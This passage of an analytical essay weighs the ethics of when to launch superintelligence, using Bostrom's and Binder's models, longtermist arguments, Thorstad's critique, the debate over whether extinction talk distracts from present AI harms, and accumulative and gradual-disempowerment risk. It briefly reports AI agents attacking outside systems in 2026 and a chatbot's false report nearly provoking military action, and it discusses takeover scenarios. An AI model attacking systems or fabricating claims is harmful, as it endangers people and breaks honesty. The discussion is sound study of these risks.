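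p = m/(m + k)

This is Bostrom's formula with m₁ set to zero. If m is 0.1% and k is 0.1, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to about 1%. If the risk starts at 50%, that takes around 39 years. The two models give such different dates mainly because the average person is far more likely to die in a given year than humanity is to go extinct.

Binder's model also implies that safety research could backfire. Suppose a government believes that it has a 1% chance each year of being destroyed in a war, and that superintelligence would protect it. By the same formula, it would launch once the risk from AI fell to 9%. If researchers published a method that cut the risk from 20% to 8%, the government would launch, even though humanity would do better to wait until the risk was 1%.

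### What the critics dispute

The 1,400 years are an assumption, and a lower figure would change the results much more than a higher one. In the main example, if people lived for a million years after a successful launch, the best level of risk at which to launch would rise only from 19% to 20%. If success added just 20 years to their lives, it would be best to wait 20 years, until the risk had fallen to about 7%. The results also assume that everyone would get the treatments. People who couldn't get them would face the same risk of death as everyone else without living any longer.

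Another reader objected that death isn't the worst possible outcome. Someone who controlled a superintelligence might keep everyone else in permanent servitude, and technology that could keep people healthy for centuries could also be used to prolong their suffering. The basic model treats failure as immediate death for everyone, which excludes these outcomes. Including them would lower the acceptable risk, though nobody has a good way to estimate by how much.

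Most of the criticism, however, is about considering only people alive today. The mathematician Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, finds this focus very unlike Bostrom, whose earlier work did much to persuade people that the far future matters. He accuses Bostrom of making a bold case for speed while leaving himself able to retreat to the safer claim that he was only exploring one moral view.

In the online discussion, Bostrom answered similar criticism by saying he would not argue that the person-affecting view is correct. He thinks it may be one part of a more complicated morality, so its implications are worth working out. He also argues that it is closer to how governments behave, since they spend far more on their present citizens than on people who might live thousands of years from now. According to *Superintelligence 27*, part of an online reading group on his 2014 book, he had already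 written in the book that the person-affecting view favours speed.

Bostrom states the restriction in both the subtitle and the abstract. But the abstract opens with the surgery comparison as a general claim about superintelligence, which a reader could easily take as his overall view. The comparison is also weaker when applied to humanity, because other people live on after a patient dies, whereas a failed launch could leave nobody alive.

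A harder problem for the paper is that existing people care about more than their own lives. Bostrom thinks this roughly cancels out, because grandparents who would wait for their grandchildren's sake are balanced by grandchildren who would hurry for their grandparents' sake. Häggström points out that this includes only people alive today, while he also cares about future generations. Concern for people not yet born doesn't cancel out in the same way, because they don't need an early launch.

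Even modest concern for future generations can delay the best launch date a lot. One reader adapted the model to people who would give up 10% of their own life expectancy for all future generations, which in the main example means about 809 years instead of 899. They would wait roughly 20 years instead of 9.5, and the risk at launch would fall from 19% to 7%. They lose little by waiting longer because life expectancy changes slowly around the date that maximizes it. This may be the most useful result in the discussion, since it holds even for people who care mostly about themselves.

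Another reader pointed to a footnote in which Bostrom lets the risk stand for the expected share of people who die. As in Jones's model, a 19% chance that everyone dies then counts the same as a launch certain to kill 19% of people, or about 1.6 billion, and give everyone else 1,400 years of life. Hardly anyone would approve of that launch, but anyone who cares at all about the future should prefer it to a 19% chance of extinction, because humanity could recover.

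Bostrom replied that killing people on purpose may be worse than letting technology advance, even if the expected number of deaths is the same. He added that some people would object to such unequal outcomes, even if everyone had faced the same odds. These differences are real but only partly answer the objection, because a developer that launches a system with a known 19% risk of killing everyone is also acting deliberately.

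Häggström doubts that many people would accept anything like these risks for a very long life. He expects an ordinary person would reject even a 1% chance of being killed by AI in 2030 in exchange for the prospect of living to 1,000. He cites no survey, and people who are already very ill might answer differently. His larger complaint is that the paper doesn't mention consent. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone launches superintelligence.

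Another critic argued that the surgery comparison gives the patient no say in the decision. Bostrom replied that a patient can decide for himself and still want someone to work out the risks first. That is a good defence of calculating the risks, but the surgeon would still need the patient's permission to operate.

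## How counting future generations changes the comparison

On the impersonal view, people who might live in the future matter as much as people alive now. Nearly everyone who could ever live would live in the future, so nearly all of B and L, the benefit and the loss in the comparison, would fall to them. Delay would therefore lose far less than extinction, though the loss from delay may seem enormous on this view. The hard question is whether to accept the view at all.

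### Why safety outweighs speed

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated how many lives humanity forgoes by delaying space settlement. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, has around 10¹³ stars. If each could support ten billion people, humanity would forgo more than ten trillion possible lives for every second of delay. If the people were minds running on computers powered by the stars, the figure would be about 10²⁹ a second. Nobody yet has the technology for either kind of settlement, and Bostrom assumes that the lives would be worth living.

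This looks like an argument for the greatest possible hurry. He replies that galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay people could cause would last for years or decades. Suppose the future could last T years and each year is worth v. A delay of D years loses v × D. Lowering the probability of extinction by Δ gains Δ × v × T. The two are equal when

D = Δ × T

If the future could last a billion years, lowering the risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of ten million years, and a one-year delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by more than one in a billion. These figures depend only on the length of the future. The value of a year, v, cancels out, so they are the same whether a second of delay forgoes ten trillion lives or 10²⁹. Bostrom concludes that people who want to maximise total wellbeing should follow the maxim "Minimize existential risk!"

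Some supporters of rapid AI development, often called accelerationists, also count future generations, but they argue against delay. In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) describe the accelerationists' claim that humanity loses a galaxy for each year of delay. They answer that humanity would lose the whole cosmos if it went extinct, so even if the claim is true, it supports caution. If a billion galaxies are within reach, a year's delay loses one of them, while a 1% risk of extinction loses ten million on average. The three authors want developers to go slowly until existential risk is negligible, for example below 0.001% a century.

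Both sides can also misunderstand each other because the phrase "astronomical waste" has changed meaning. According to *astronomical waste*, an entry on an effective altruism forum, Bostrom meant the value lost if humanity expands late, but writers now tend to mean the value lost if it never expands.

Accelerationists could still be right to hurry if delay made extinction more likely. For example, a pandemic might strike before superintelligence is built, or careful developers might lose their lead to reckless ones. But this case for hurrying depends on the risk of extinction, and the galaxies lost through delay add almost nothing to it.

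### What longtermism implies for job losses

Longtermism is the view that making the far future go well should be a moral priority. Greaves and MacAskill (2021) defend a stronger claim in *The case for strong longtermism*. They argue that in the most important decisions, such as how a society spends its money, the best options are those that are nearly the best for the far future, and that most of their benefits come then. They define the far future as everything after about a century from now.

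Their case depends on the average number of future lives across all possibilities, which a few very large possibilities can dominate. A 50% chance that nobody lives after us only halves the average. But if the alternative is ten billion lives a century for a million years, a 1% chance of a trillion lives a century for 100 million years would multiply the average by about 100. Their main estimate is 10²⁴ future lives. Their most cautious estimate, 10¹⁴, leaves out space settlement and digital minds and assumes that humanity lasts about as long as a typical mammal species.

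They then compare two ways to spend $100. Bednets against malaria save a life for about $4,000, so $100 saves 0.025 lives. For AI safety, they assume a 0.1% chance of an AI catastrophe this century and suppose that $1 billion would prevent 1% of such catastrophes. Each $100 then lowers the risk by one in a trillion, which saves an expected 100 lives on the cautious estimate and a trillion on the main one. They admit that no hard evidence supports these figures and say that the neglect of AI safety is crucial to the argument. AI safety gets more money and attention now than in 2021, so an extra $100 probably achieves less.

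The same reasoning gives most job losses a low priority. In the earlier example, a 5% fall in everyone's consumption for ten years was as bad as a 0.2% extinction risk. With γ = 2, each person loses the equivalent of about 0.09 years of ordinary life, out of 40. Someone who expects humanity to last another million years, with today's population and living standards, would compare that loss with a million years instead of 40, making it only as bad as an extinction risk of one in 11 million.

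This assumes that the harm ends. Greaves and MacAskill accept that the effects of most actions fade, but they point to persistent states, which last extremely long once the world enters them. Extinction is one, and the kind of AI-backed dictatorship described earlier could be another, particularly if it eventually handed power to a superintelligence with the dictator's goals. Suppose that mass unemployment made such a regime more likely by one in a million, because workers who can't strike have less power to resist it, and that life under it was half as good. Over a million years, that small change in probability would be nearly six times as bad as the lost consumption. On this view, the most important question about job losses is whether they shift power permanently, and the employment data so far provide little evidence about that.

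### Whether future people count as much

Greaves and MacAskill acknowledge that the argument fails if people apply even a modest rate of pure time preference, which means giving a benefit less weight simply because it comes later. At 1% a year, the entire future is worth about 100 years at today's weight, however long it lasts. Reducing risk by one percentage point then justifies a delay of about one year instead of ten million.

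Growiec (2024), in *Existential Risk from Transformative AI*, gives three reasons why people discount future benefits in practice: they are impatient, they or their children may not live to enjoy a later benefit, and the distant future is uncertain. The last two are good reasons to expect less from the future, but they don't make a benefit matter less if it does arrive. Impatience is a fact about human psychology, and it is hard to see why it should determine how much strangers' lives count. At a discount rate of 1% a year, one death today would outweigh 20,000 deaths a thousand years from now.

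Most moral philosophers reject pure time preference. Economists are more divided, and in one survey of specialists 38% supported setting its rate at zero. A more plausible reason to favour the present is that people may owe more to their contemporaries than to strangers in the distant future, much as parents owe more to their own children. Greaves and MacAskill doubt that this would reduce the weight of future people enough to defeat their argument. That seems right for a future of 10²⁴ lives, unless people's weight keeps shrinking without limit the further in the future they live.

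A deeper objection is that if humanity dies out, nobody is left to miss the lives that might have followed. On a person-affecting view, the loss therefore falls only on those who die. Many people find this convincing when a couple decides not to have a child, but much less so when humanity ends.

Even if this objection is right, the far future still carries some weight in the comparison. Large numbers of people would still exist under a permanent dictatorship, and their lives could be much better or worse. Greaves and MacAskill therefore think that reducing the risks of superintelligence is valuable even to many people who see no loss in future generations never being born.

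Some stricter person-affecting views reject this too, because different policies lead to different people being born, so no particular person is better or worse off. The same reasoning would excuse governments from protecting future generations against climate change, since climate policy also affects who is born, and that is a good reason to reject the strictest views. Rejecting them helps less with an AI takeover that leaves no people behind, because the argument then depends on whether the AI systems are conscious and can have good or bad lives.

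The impersonal view also implies that preventing extinction would be harmful if future lives were on average worse than nothing. Improving those lives would still be good.

### Tiny probabilities and unpredictable effects

Multiplying probabilities by enormous payoffs can lead to absurd decisions. In the thought experiment Pascal's mugging, a stranger asks for your wallet and promises an astronomically large reward tomorrow. However little you believe him, he can name a reward large enough to make handing over the wallet the better bet on average. Critics say that longtermists similarly ask for money now in return for a tiny chance of saving a vast future.

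Greaves and MacAskill consider reliance on tiny chances of enormous benefits one of the weakest points in their case. They ask whether someone should save a thousand people for certain or take a one in a trillion chance of saving a quintillion (10¹⁸). The gamble saves a thousand times as many people on average, but it will almost certainly save no one, and the thousand will die. It seems at least permissible to save the thousand.

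Refusing all such gambles also has drawbacks. Suppose someone is offered a series of bets, each slightly less likely to win than the one before but with a far larger prize. If she accepts the first and rejects the last, and her preferences are consistent, she must at some point turn down a vastly larger prize because its probability is slightly lower.

Growiec replies that AI risk isn't a case of Pascal's mugging, because the chance of extinction this century is not tiny and safety research could lower it noticeably. This is a good answer for a whole society. Greaves and MacAskill assume that spending $1 billion lowers the risk by one in 100,000, which is larger than a cyclist's one in a million chance of dying on a 35-mile ride. The answer is less convincing for an individual, because by the same figures a donor who gives $10,000 lowers the risk by one in ten billion.

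Growiec's answer also doesn't address the size of the future. Although a 10% chance of catastrophe is nothing like a mugger's promise, an estimate of 10²⁴ future lives is somewhat like one, because it comes mainly from small chances of settling space or creating digital minds. People who distrust such estimates can use a more cautious estimate of 10¹⁴, which still gives the far future priority.

Another worry is that nobody can predict what will help people thousands of years from now. Even a shopping trip can change who meets whom, and so who is born centuries later. Greaves and MacAskill answer that such effects are as likely to be good as bad, so they cancel out. They think safety research is different because it has an intended effect and is more likely to make AI safer than more dangerous.

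Greaves and MacAskill also discuss a harder case. Someone in the Middle Ages who wanted to help the far future might have tried to spread Christianity, perhaps by force, without thinking of encouraging science. People today may be missing something just as important. Greaves and MacAskill reply that people can only act on what they know, and can spend some of their money on learning more. This reply defends the decision as reasonable but gives little confidence in the result. Safety research can backfire, for instance if it persuades a government to launch early, as in Binder's model. Whether a measure helps or harms is least doubtful when it prevents a specific catastrophe in the next few decades.

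### If the danger never ends

The billion-year calculation assumes that humanity, having survived superintelligence, will go on surviving. Thorstad, the critic of instrumental convergence, questions this in *High risk, low reward*. In his simplest model, humanity faces the same probability r of extinction every century, and each century it survives is worth v. The expected value of the future is then

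v × (1 − r)/r

With r = 20%, humanity has an 80% chance of surviving this century, a 64% chance of surviving the next one too, and so on. Adding these chances gives an expected future of four centuries. With r = 0.1%, the expected future is 999 centuries.

Suppose people reduce this century's risk from 20% to 19% but can't change the risk in later centuries. The expected future grows from 4 centuries to 4.05, a gain of five years. In Bostrom's calculation, a reduction of one percentage point was worth ten million years. Even eliminating this century's risk would add only one century, because the next century would be just as dangerous. People who think existential risk is very high therefore have less reason to think reducing it is astronomically valuable, unless the danger will soon pass.

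If later centuries are better than this one, reducing the risk is worth more, but perhaps not enough. With r = 20%, cutting this century's risk by a tenth (from 20% to 18%) is worth half a century like the present one if each century's value grows in proportion to the number of centuries, and 4.5 such centuries if it grows with the square of that number.

The result changes much more if the danger is temporary. The table shows how many centuries the same cut is worth when the risk stays at 20% for a while and then falls.

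| Length of the dangerous period | Later risk 1% a century | Later risk 0.1% | Later risk 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 centuries | 1.6 | 16 | 160 |
| 5 centuries | 0.9 | 8.3 | 82 |
| 10 centuries | 0.4 | 2.8 | 26.9 |
| 50 centuries | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The paper's text gives 160 centuries for a two-century period of danger followed by a 0.1% risk, but its formula and table give 16.

Thorstad examines three reasons to expect the danger to pass and finds none convincing. Humanity might become wiser, but nobody has explained how this would cut the risk a hundredfold. Richer societies might spend more on safety, but new technology may create dangers faster than spending removes them. Settling other planets would protect people from asteroids, but natural risks are a small part of the total. The philosopher Toby Ord, whom Thorstad cites, puts all natural risks this century at about one in 10,000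 and total existential risk at one in six. Settlement would also probably not protect people from a misaligned superintelligence, which could likely reach Mars too.

In a footnote, Thorstad sets aside a fourth possibility, that AI itself could end the danger. This possibility matters most for the choice about superintelligence. If dangers other than AI carry a 20% risk each century, and a successful launch would cut this to 0.1%, the future would be worth 4 centuries without superintelligence and 999 after a successful launch. Launching would then be better than never launching as long as the risk from the launch itself was below 99.6%.

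That gives no reason to launch immediately. A risk of 20% a century is only about 0.2% a year. If safety work lowers the risk from AI by about 10% a year (k = 0.1), Binder's formula implies waiting until the risk from AI has fallen to about 2%. Thorstad's objection is therefore much weaker against someone who expects superintelligence to protect humanity, but nobody has shown that it would. It might instead produce a stream of new and more dangerous technologies.

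### Where the two views agree

If someone unsure which moral view is right weights each by how plausible it seems, the impersonal view would determine almost every choice. Even if she gives it only a 1% chance of being right, 1% of 10²⁴ lives is still vastly more than the 8 billion people alive now. This is the problem of Pascal's mugging applied to moral theories. A safer approach is to look for policies that do well on both views.

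Growiec argues that AI risk deserves priority even for someone who cares only about people alive today, because the danger may be just decades away. Greaves and MacAskill's figures allow a rough check. With their assumed 0.1% chance of catastrophe, and counting only the 8 billion people now living, $100 spent on AI safety saves 0.008 lives, a third as many as $100 spent on bednets. If the chance is 1%, and $1 billion still removes a hundredth of the risk, $100 saves 0.08 lives, three times as many as bednets. The two are equal at about 0.3%, slightly below the superforecasters' 0.38% and far below the AI researchers' median of 10%. Growiec's conclusion therefore holds for most published estimates of the risk, provided that safety spending is as effective as assumed.

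The views differ more on when to launch. The next table compares the best waiting times from the earlier formulas when the risk starts at 50%. The last column gives the wait that maximizes humanity's chance of survival, assuming a 0.1% yearly risk of extinction from other causes.

| How fast safety improves (k) | Best wait for people alive today | Best wait for humanity's survival |
|---|---|---|
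| 0.02 | None | 118 years |
| 0.1 | 9.5 years | 39 years |
| 0.5 | 4.8 years | 11 years |
| 2 | 1.9 years | 3.5 years |

If safety work is fast, the two views differ by only a few years, and both reject an immediate launch. If it is slow, they conflict sharply. With a wait of 118 years, almost everyone alive today would die before the launch, while launching at once would carry an even chance of losing the whole future. Bostrom had already described this conflict between speed and safety in 2003.

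## Whether existential risk and present harms compete for attention

Many critics argue that talk of human extinction leads governments, funders and researchers to neglect the harm AI is already doing. If they are right, discussing extinction could hurt people even if the risk turns out to be imaginary.

### The distraction argument

The Future of Life Institute's 2023 call for a six-month pause cited "Stochastic Parrots", a paper on the dangers of language models. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who wrote the paper, objected to the letter. Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research* quotes their statement, which agreed with some of the letter's proposals, such as watermarking synthetic media, but said that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them. DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic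 Parrots* calls the harms from AI "real and present" and attributes them to the people and companies that deploy automated systems. In Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, Alex Hanna and Bender (2023) gave examples, including wrongful arrests, defamation and deepfake pornography.

O'Sullivan, in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, explains why AI companies might welcome talk of extinction. A product that could end the world must be extraordinarily powerful, which helps its maker raise money. The maker also knows most about the danger, so governments ask it for advice. The resulting rules apply mainly to future systems, while little changes for warehouse workers whose pace is set by software, or for moderators who view violent and abusive material to train AI filters.

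*Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025), a position paper from the nonprofit AlgorithmWatch, also argues that extinction is a convenient risk for a company to worry about, because profits continue if it never happens and no longer matter if it does. This argument became less convincing in 2026, when OpenAI paused some of its training because its agents had attacked outside systems, since fear of losing control can evidently cost a company money now.

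Writing in *Noema* in 2023, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues accepted that most people who warn of extinction are sincere. They worried that these warnings compete with other issues for attention, because governments pass only so many laws a year and academics have only so much time. In *Wharton's Mollick*, Mills (2026) interviewed the business professor Ethan Mollick, who thinks people should obviously worry about an apocalypse but fears that it "is stealing all the attention". He would like governments to encourage AI that helps workers instead of replacing them.

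These critics make claims about public concern, about money and research, and about law, and each claim needs its own evidence. The public could remain as worried about biased software as before even if funders and lawmakers turned to other problems.

### Public concern

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Hoes and Gilardi tested the claim about public concern in three online experiments with 10,800 people. They ran Study 1 in February 2024 with 3,000 Americans, Study 2 in May with 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and Study 3 in June with 4,800 Americans. Participants read five news headlines, each with a short opening text, about either AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits, while a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that only the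 topic would differ between the groups that read them.

Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely those harms were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. The table shows how the existential-risk headlines changed these ratings. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. Testing that many would produce about three significant results by chance alone, so they also calculated p-values adjusted for the number of tests.

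| Rating | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI can cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI can cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Immediate harm is likely | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
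| Immediate harm would have a large impact | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Six of the seven ratings of immediate harm rose, whereas they should have fallen if extinction stories distracted people. Only one of the rises was clearly more than chance. The seventh rating, in Study 2, fell by 0.42 points, which just missed significance after the adjustment. Study 3 was larger and found no such fall. Its reported p-value implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4, so a drop as large as the one in Study 2 looks unlikely.

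The impact ratings are hard to interpret. Participants rated the impact of existential harms about as high as that of immediate ones, which is strange given that existential harms include human extinction. They may have been rating how seriously they took each problem.

A blog post, *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, overstates the study's findings when it cites them as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true". The questionnaire asked everyone about immediate harms, which reminded them that those harms existed. In ordinary life, someone who reads five articles about extinction may never see any about wrongful arrests. The experiments also measured the effect of a single short reading in 2024, not of months of news coverage like that of autumn 2026. In a University of Zurich press release, Hoes said more cautiously that discussion of long-term risks is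 "not automatically" at the expense of present problems.

Warnings of extinction may also distract people less than the critics fear. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people and concluded that concern rises when the message is about jobs, relationships or mental health. They argue that warnings of extinction have not led to lasting public action because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and can't picture themselves in such a scenario.

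### Money and research

The claim about money is harder to test because it depends on what donors would have done otherwise. Suppose foundations spend $100 million a year on AI's present harms and nothing on existential risk. Warnings of extinction then attract new donors, and annual spending rises to $250 million, with $110 million going to present harms. The share spent on present harms has fallen from 100% to 44%, but the people working on them have $10 million more a year. If the total had stayed at $100 million and the foundations had split it evenly, those people would have lost half their funding.

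Loi and colleagues report that Open Philanthropy, a large foundation, has directed $336 million to AI safety research. The figure comes from a 2023 forum post and doesn't show what the foundation would otherwise have funded. Loi and colleagues also looked at job advertisements at OpenAI and Anthropic on one day in August 2025 and found fewer research posts on AI's effects on society than on speculative dangers. Their reading was informal, and a company that cared less about extinction might have hired more people to build products rather than to study those effects.

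Swoboda and colleagues examine each premise of the distraction argument and cite evidence that organisations working on present harms have continued to raise money. In August 2023, for example, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased software, $1.33 million over three years, compared with $0.57 million over five years in 2021. That November, ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on AI's present effects. These examples make a collapse in funding unlikely, but the organisations might have received more if nobody had been talking about extinction.

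The critics also think that talk of extinction attracts investors to AI. Swoboda and colleagues agree that investment grew, with funding for generative AI rising nearly eightfold in a year to $25.2 billion in 2023, but they think the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation. ChatGPT's success surely explains most of the increase. Open Philanthropy's $336 million is little more than 1% of what investors put into generative AI that year, so commercial development takes far more money and talent than either kind of safety work takes from the other.

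O'Sullivan worries that young researchers choose to study superintelligence over present harms because it offers more money and prestige. This may be the most plausible form of diversion, since time spent on a thesis about one topic is not available for the other. Measuring it would require knowing what those researchers would have studied otherwise, and many might have worked on making AI more capable.

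### Law and influence

O'Sullivan's main legal examples are President Biden's 2023 executive order, which put its most demanding duties on the developers of very large models, and the British taskforce that became the AI Security Institute, which concentrates on extreme risks. Swoboda and colleagues reply that Biden's order also covered bias, fraud and lost jobs. They also point to California, where in 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes but vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models, saying it might hold back innovation.

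Events since then have been more mixed. In 2025 Newsom signed a law on catastrophic risk and another on companion chatbots. He vetoed a bill to restrict how employers use software to discipline and dismiss workers, because he thought it too broad. In January 2025 President Trump revoked Biden's order, removing both its duties on large models and its measures against bias. In these cases, reluctance to burden business was the main obstacle to rules on present harms, and it also blocked rules on catastrophic risk.

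The European Union's AI Act also deals with both existential risk and present harms. Its bans on practices such as social scoring began to apply in February 2025, and its rules for the most capable models followed six months later, but it left its rules on AI in hiring until after that.

Loi and colleagues offer better evidence about who gets heard. In 2022, an Open Philanthropy fellowship programme placed an adviser with Senator Martin Heinrich, who then became one of four senators leading the Senate's work on AI. This shows that people worried about extinction gained access to the Senate, but not that they controlled its work on AI. The senators held nine forums with outside experts in 2023, and only one was mainly about long-term risk and doomsday scenarios. Others covered work, elections and privacy.

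Swoboda and colleagues doubt that talk of extinction is what made technology executives prominent. Tobacco and energy executives were influential too, and they usually played down the dangers of their products. The distraction argument can also serve a company's interests. Nick Clegg made it in 2023 while he ran global affairs at Meta, and a Google vice president co-wrote the Noema essay with three others. On the other side, one of Swoboda's co-authors works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk. These connections are a reason to check the arguments carefully, but they don't show which side is right.

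Even if talk of extinction had every effect critics describe, people might still pay as much attention to present harms, because worry about one danger of a technology can draw attention to others. Swoboda and colleagues concede that some conflict is real. For example, a developer worried about bias might spend its time removing prejudiced text from training data, which would do little to prevent a takeover. They still conclude that the claims of distraction are "largely unsupported". That seems a fair description of the evidence on law up to 2024, but it doesn't prove that no distraction occurs. The British institute's staff can't spend the same hours testing a model for bioweapons knowledge and investigating welfare software, and nobody knows whether Britain would have hired them to investigate welfare software if it hadn't been worried about bioweapons.

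Both sides may also overlook many of the people affected. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that Britain's House of Lords called fears for human existence exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate dangers such as cyberattacks and disinformation. The paper objects that neither concern properly describes the harm AI may do in poorer countries, and mentions Kenya, which had disinformation campaigns before modern chatbots existed.

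### The opposite charge

If attention is limited, a focus on present harms could also lead people to neglect severe dangers that haven't happened yet. Richards and colleagues deny this. They claim that giving priority to existential risk may impair work on known harms but that "the converse is not true", because solving present problems would also help to prevent extinction. For example, protecting people from manipulation by today's chatbots might protect them from a superintelligence. Solving present problems would sometimes help in this way, but fixing a biased hiring program does little to reveal whether a far more capable system is hiding its goals. Their claim is also hard to reconcile with their own premise that attention is finite.

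A 2023 editorial in *Nature* told readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar* criticises the editorial, and its title sums up the principle that the worse a possible disaster is, the lower its probability must be before people can safely ignore it, so calling a danger speculative is not enough to dismiss it.

Richards and colleagues compare AI with asteroids, which society spends little on because a large impact is so unlikely. But Toby Ord puts the existential risk from asteroids and comets at about one in a million over the next century. Superforecasters, who are among the least worried groups surveyed, put the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, nearly 4,000 times as high. Anyone who rejects their estimate is disagreeing about how likely the catastrophe is, and the asteroid comparison doesn't help settle that.

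There are also political reasons to expect neglect of distant dangers. People whom a computer has wrongly accused can complain, sue and vote, while a catastrophe has no victims until it happens. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, mention warnings during the COVID-19 pandemic that tunnel vision was drawing attention away from climate change and nuclear proliferation. This is an anecdote, though, and there is no better evidence that present harms draw attention from distant dangers than that the reverse happens. The experiments by Hoes and Gilardi could help test whether distant dangers are neglected, because one group read only about immediate risks, but their main analysis concerns distraction from present harms.

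### How present harms could become existential

Present harms and existential risks may be connected, although the dispute assumes they are separate. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen argue that existing AI could be what Ord calls an existential risk factor, something that wouldn't destroy humanity's future by itself but makes such a catastrophe more likely or harder to prevent. The standard example is a war between great powers. Recommendation algorithms that spread false stories could make people less willing to follow health advice in a pandemic, and a race between countries to build better AI could raise the chance of nuclear war or lead developers to neglect safety.

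Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026) describes an example that CNN first reported. In the spring of 2026, an American military analyst used a chatbot to write a report on a Chinese ship in the Middle East. The chatbot wrongly stated that the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The military prepared to board the ship, and planes had taken off before officials discovered the mistake. One of CNN's sources said AI "almost started a war". That may be an exaggeration, since people caught the error in time, but the danger came from the system's unreliability rather than from too much intelligence.

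A risk factor matters more when the risk it worsens is larger. Ord estimated the existential risk over the next century at about 0.1% from nuclear war, 3% from engineered pandemics and 10% from misaligned AI. If present-day AI raised the nuclear risk by half, it would add 0.05 percentage points. If competition over today's AI products raised the risk from misaligned AI by a tenth, it would add 1 percentage point. Someone who accepts figures like Ord's should therefore worry most about present effects that make later AI systems less safe.

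In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes a decisive catastrophe, such as a takeover by a superintelligence, from accumulative risk, which builds up from many smaller harms. Manipulation, insecure computer systems, surveillance and economic disruption could each weaken society and make the others worse, until a shock that society could once have survived causes an irreversible collapse.

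Whether harms accumulate like this depends on how well society repairs them. In an invented example, AI does 5 units of damage each year, and courts, journalists and regulators repair a fifth of the outstanding damage. The damage levels off at 25 units, because a fifth of 25 is 5. But if the damage also weakens these institutions, so that they can repair only a tenth each year once it passes 20 units, it heads towards 50 units instead. If society collapses at 40 units, it would collapse after about 19 years, even though AI did the same amount of damage every year.

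Kasirzadeh's argument is most convincing when AI damages the institutions that would otherwise correct its harms, as when disinformation destroys trust in courts and newspapers. Many societies have recovered from wars and depressions, so her argument also depends on the damage from AI being unusually hard to repair.

Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues describe another route in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that economies and governments serve people's interests partly because they need people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI can fill those roles better, competition pushes each company and government to use it, and human influence declines without anyone deciding that it should. People now use their influence in one area to protect themselves in another, for instance by voting for laws that limit companies. They would lose that protection if their influence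 declined everywhere at once. This could happen without any AI system seeking power, so LeCun's reasons for doubting that AI would want to dominate don't apply.

Even if people still owned the AI systems and could reliably tell them to act in human interests, control would stay with the owners, and most people would lose power to a few. That would still be an existential catastrophe if nobody could reverse it. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that even the owners would keep much control for long, because those who insisted on making decisions themselves would lose to rivals who left everything to AI.

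### From lost jobs to political weakness

The path from unemployment to political weakness is a good test of this argument, because people can examine each step separately:

1. **AI replaces most human work.** This hasn't happened, and it depends on AI becoming far more reliable, which is close to assuming AGI.

2. **Workers lose their bargaining power.** This would very likely follow. A strike works only if the employer needs the strikers. Governments would also depend less on workers for money. Individual income taxes and payroll taxes provide more than four fifths of US federal revenue, and much of that comes from wages. If wages collapsed, the government would have to tax companies and the owners of capital instead, and would have more reason to listen to them.

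3. **Governments stop listening to people they don't need.** Here the evidence conflicts. Countries that live on oil money need little from their citizens, and the political scientist Michael Ross found in 2001 that oil wealth went together with less democracy. But when Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) followed individual countries over long periods, they found no general tendency for oil to make them less democratic. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Pensioners are another counterexample. They can't strike and mostly don't work, but politicians court them because they vote.

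4. **The loss becomes permanent.** A government that ignores its people can still lose an election or face a revolt. To make its power permanent it would probably need AI systems that could replace its police and soldiers, as in the dictatorships discussed earlier, or that could persuade people to accept it.

If the four steps have probabilities of 40%, 80%, 30% and 20%, each assuming that the earlier steps have happened, the whole path has a probability of about 2%. These numbers are invented, and different guesses would give a very different figure, but even an unlikely path can matter. The third step looks like the best place to intervene, since Norway's experience suggests that strong democratic institutions can survive if they exist before the money arrives.

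Loi and colleagues propose a similar path, in which human rights violations erode democracy, which makes countries less able to cooperate, so they fail to deal with threats to their existence. They consider this about as plausible as a catastrophe from misaligned AI, and complain that longtermists pay it much less attention. They admit that nobody has done the research to show this bias. But the complaint has some force, because misalignment fits more easily into a formula with a single launch date and a single probability of failure, which is not evidence that it is more dangerous.

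### Measures that serve both concerns

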